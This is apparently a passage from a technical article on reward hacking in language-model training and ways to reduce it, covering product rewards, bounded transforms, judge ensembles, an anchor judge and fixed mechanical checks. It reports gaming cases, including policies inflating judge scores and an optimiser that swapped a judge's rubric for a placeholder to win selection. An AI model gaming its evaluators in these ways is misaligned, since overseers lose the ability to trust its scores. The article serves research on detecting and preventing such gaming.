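The same method also reduced gaming when the pass-or-fail check was a language model's verdict on whether the policy's story beat a human one. Training on that verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate with a different judge, but more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. Training on the product of the two scores kept the stories much closer to the human range. Damani and colleagues had to give the discriminator summaries instead of full stories, because on full text it relied heavily on length and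 training became unstable.

### Diminishing returns and the logical "and"

An older proposal reaches a product by way of a sum. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a reward model's score r and the score r₀ of a reference answer that is good enough. They train on

u = log σ(r − r₀)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r₀) is the probability that a person prefers the answer to the reference. The transformed score rises steeply while an answer is worse than the reference and levels off once it is clearly better. Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 1, training multiplies the odds of producing the second answer rather than the first by 10 if it uses raw scores, but by only about 1.01 if it uses transformed scores.

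Adding the transformed scores for several qualities gives the logarithm of the product of the probabilities that the answer is good in each respect. If the judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the answer is good in every respect, so the sum acts as a logical "and". For example, people might prefer one answer to the reference 90% of the time for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness, and another 45% of the time for helpfulness and 99% for harmlessness. The raw scores add up to the same total for both answers, but the products are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the transformed scores favour the balanced answer.

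Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. They compared their method with the best of nine plain weighted sums, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. At the same distance from the starting model, their method produced more answers that beat the starting model's median on both qualities. This advantage appeared even close to the starting model, where a policy has had little chance to exploit the reward, so they attribute that part of the advantage to the "and". The gap widened further out, where gaming sets in. Their policies also used two known shortcuts less often, formatting answers as lists and advising users to see a professional.

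The evaluator for the combined test, though larger than the reward models, was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their biases. The method also replaces the choice of weights with a choice of references, which has a similar effect because a higher reference for helpfulness makes training concentrate on helpfulness for longer. The researchers set these references partly based on which plain weight had worked best.

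### Caps and their successors

More recent evidence favours limiting the score at both ends. Log σ cannot exceed zero but has no lower limit, so one very bad answer can still dominate an update. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm and uses σ(r − r₀), averaged over several reference answers. This score always lies between 0 and 1 and is steepest near the reference, where training begins.

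They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is older than GRPO and, unlike GRPO, trains a second network to predict rewards. The win rates below are against the starting model and are corrected for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
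| Wang and colleagues' transform | 47.6% |
| Score from a reward model averaged from five | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| σ(r − r₀) | 70.8% |

The clipped score failed completely, perhaps because its limits followed the running mean, so they could rise with the inflated scores. A fixed ceiling reduced gaming in a separate run. In a check on another dataset, two of the researchers preferred the trained model's answers about 70% of the time, close to the automatic judge's rate of 68.5%.

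The benefit may be smaller with current training methods than the table suggests. Fu and colleagues found a smaller effect with GRPO. They think much of the gain comes from stabilising the network that predicts rewards, and GRPO has no such network. One of their four base models, Qwen3-4B, never collapsed with the raw score. They also acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that good performance lasts longer, which makes it easier to stop training before performance drops.

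The study used one reward model at a time. In a mixed reward, adding two bounded terms would limit how much each score can contribute, but a high score on one could still make up for a low score on the other. A sum requires both scores to be high only if it adds the logarithms of the terms. A designer who wants to limit each score's contribution and also require both to be high could multiply the bounded terms.

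*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested a hard cap, min(r, B), for steering a finished model's answers. The cap reduced gaming, but it gave every answer scoring above B the same reward, and the results were sometimes worse than with no cap. In the leaflet example, capping both components at 0.5 would make the honest answer and the improved stuffed answer tie.

A cap does less harm when it applies to a secondary component of the reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewards correct solutions and adds a bonus for varied ones. It caps the bonus and gates it on correctness, so wrong answers get none. The cap leaves the reward for correctness unchanged and removes only differences in variety among answers that reach the maximum bonus.

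### Several judges

Another way to limit inflation is to make the judged score harder to raise by using several judges and taking their average or lowest score. Averaging dilutes an error that only one judge makes, and taking the lowest score blocks it, but neither reduces an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges each give an answer 0.70. A trick that raises one judge's score by 0.30 raises the average by 0.10 and leaves the lowest score unchanged. If a trick instead raises all three scores by 0.20, the average and the lowest score both rise by 0.20.

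Using the lowest score also lets one judge discourage a kind of answer by wrongly scoring it low, even if the others score it highly. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of that mistake, just as it reduces the effect of one judge's undeserved high score.

Ensembles can help a lot when their members make different errors. Fu and colleagues report that averaging the parameters of five reward models raised the win rate from 0.1% to 60.7%, even though the models differed only in random seed and learning rate. Correlated errors can survive in an ensemble, as Fu and colleagues note and as happened in the five-judge vote on former capitals.

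### A second judge that controls trust

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, use a second judge without adding its score to the reward. The policy still trains on the first judge's score, and the second score, the *anchor*, determines how much each answer influences the update. If D is the first score minus the anchor, the answer's trust is

exp(−2·max(0, D/0.1 − 1.645))

An answer keeps full trust if the first judge rates it at most about 0.16 above the anchor. Trust falls to 0.49 at a gap of 0.20 and to 0.07 at a gap of 0.30.

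STAR-GRPO accounts for how trustworthy each answer is before it computes the group average. If 15 answers score 0 and one suspicious answer scores high, ordinary GRPO gives the suspicious answer an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. Shrinking the suspicious answer's advantage afterwards would still leave the other 15 with a penalty they got only by comparison with it. STAR-GRPO gives the suspicious answer little weight in the average, so the penalty almost disappears too.

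In the test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored its answers against a rubric, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the anchor without access to the rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results but was not used in training.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
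| Gap between the two | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Criteria credited only by the training judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The training score fell while the independent score rose, which is consistent with less gaming. But much of the problem remained, since the training judge's score was still far above the independent one and the share of wrongly credited criteria fell by only about a tenth. The method also doubles the number of scoring calls.

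Tian and colleagues prove that no method based on disagreement between judges can detect a trick better than chance if the trick adds the same amount to every judge's score, because the differences between the scores stay the same. The anchor therefore has to come from a judge with different weaknesses, and the experiment doesn't show how much Gemini's weaknesses differed from GPT-4o-mini's.

### Should a fixed check outrank the judge?

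Wahi argues that a judge should not be able to override fixed mechanical checks. In a system that rewrites an AI agent's instructions, a change takes effect only if it passes these checks and the judge approves it. The system then keeps the change only if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall. This method filters changes to a prompt, so it is indirect evidence about training a policy.

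Over roughly 50 rounds, the system blocked or reversed 13 changes. In six cases, the judge had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Measuring the pass rate afterward caught those six. The judge and the mechanical checks missed them because they could not predict from the text how a change would behave.

Fixed checks also made mistakes. One compared an extracted passage with a reference passage and required at least half of the distinct words across the two to appear in both. It failed correct extractions that left out boilerplate or used an ellipsis. Another check allowed only one new example per round, although the system's instructions allowed up to three, so changes that added two or three failed. A check that searched for instructions to read files or run commands could catch only the wordings on its list.

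A mechanical selection rule can be gamed like any other metric. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's output, so it silently gave everything a default rating of 3 out of 5. These default ratings happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original judge's were, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96. The selection rule therefore promoted the placeholder as the best candidate until a person noticed.
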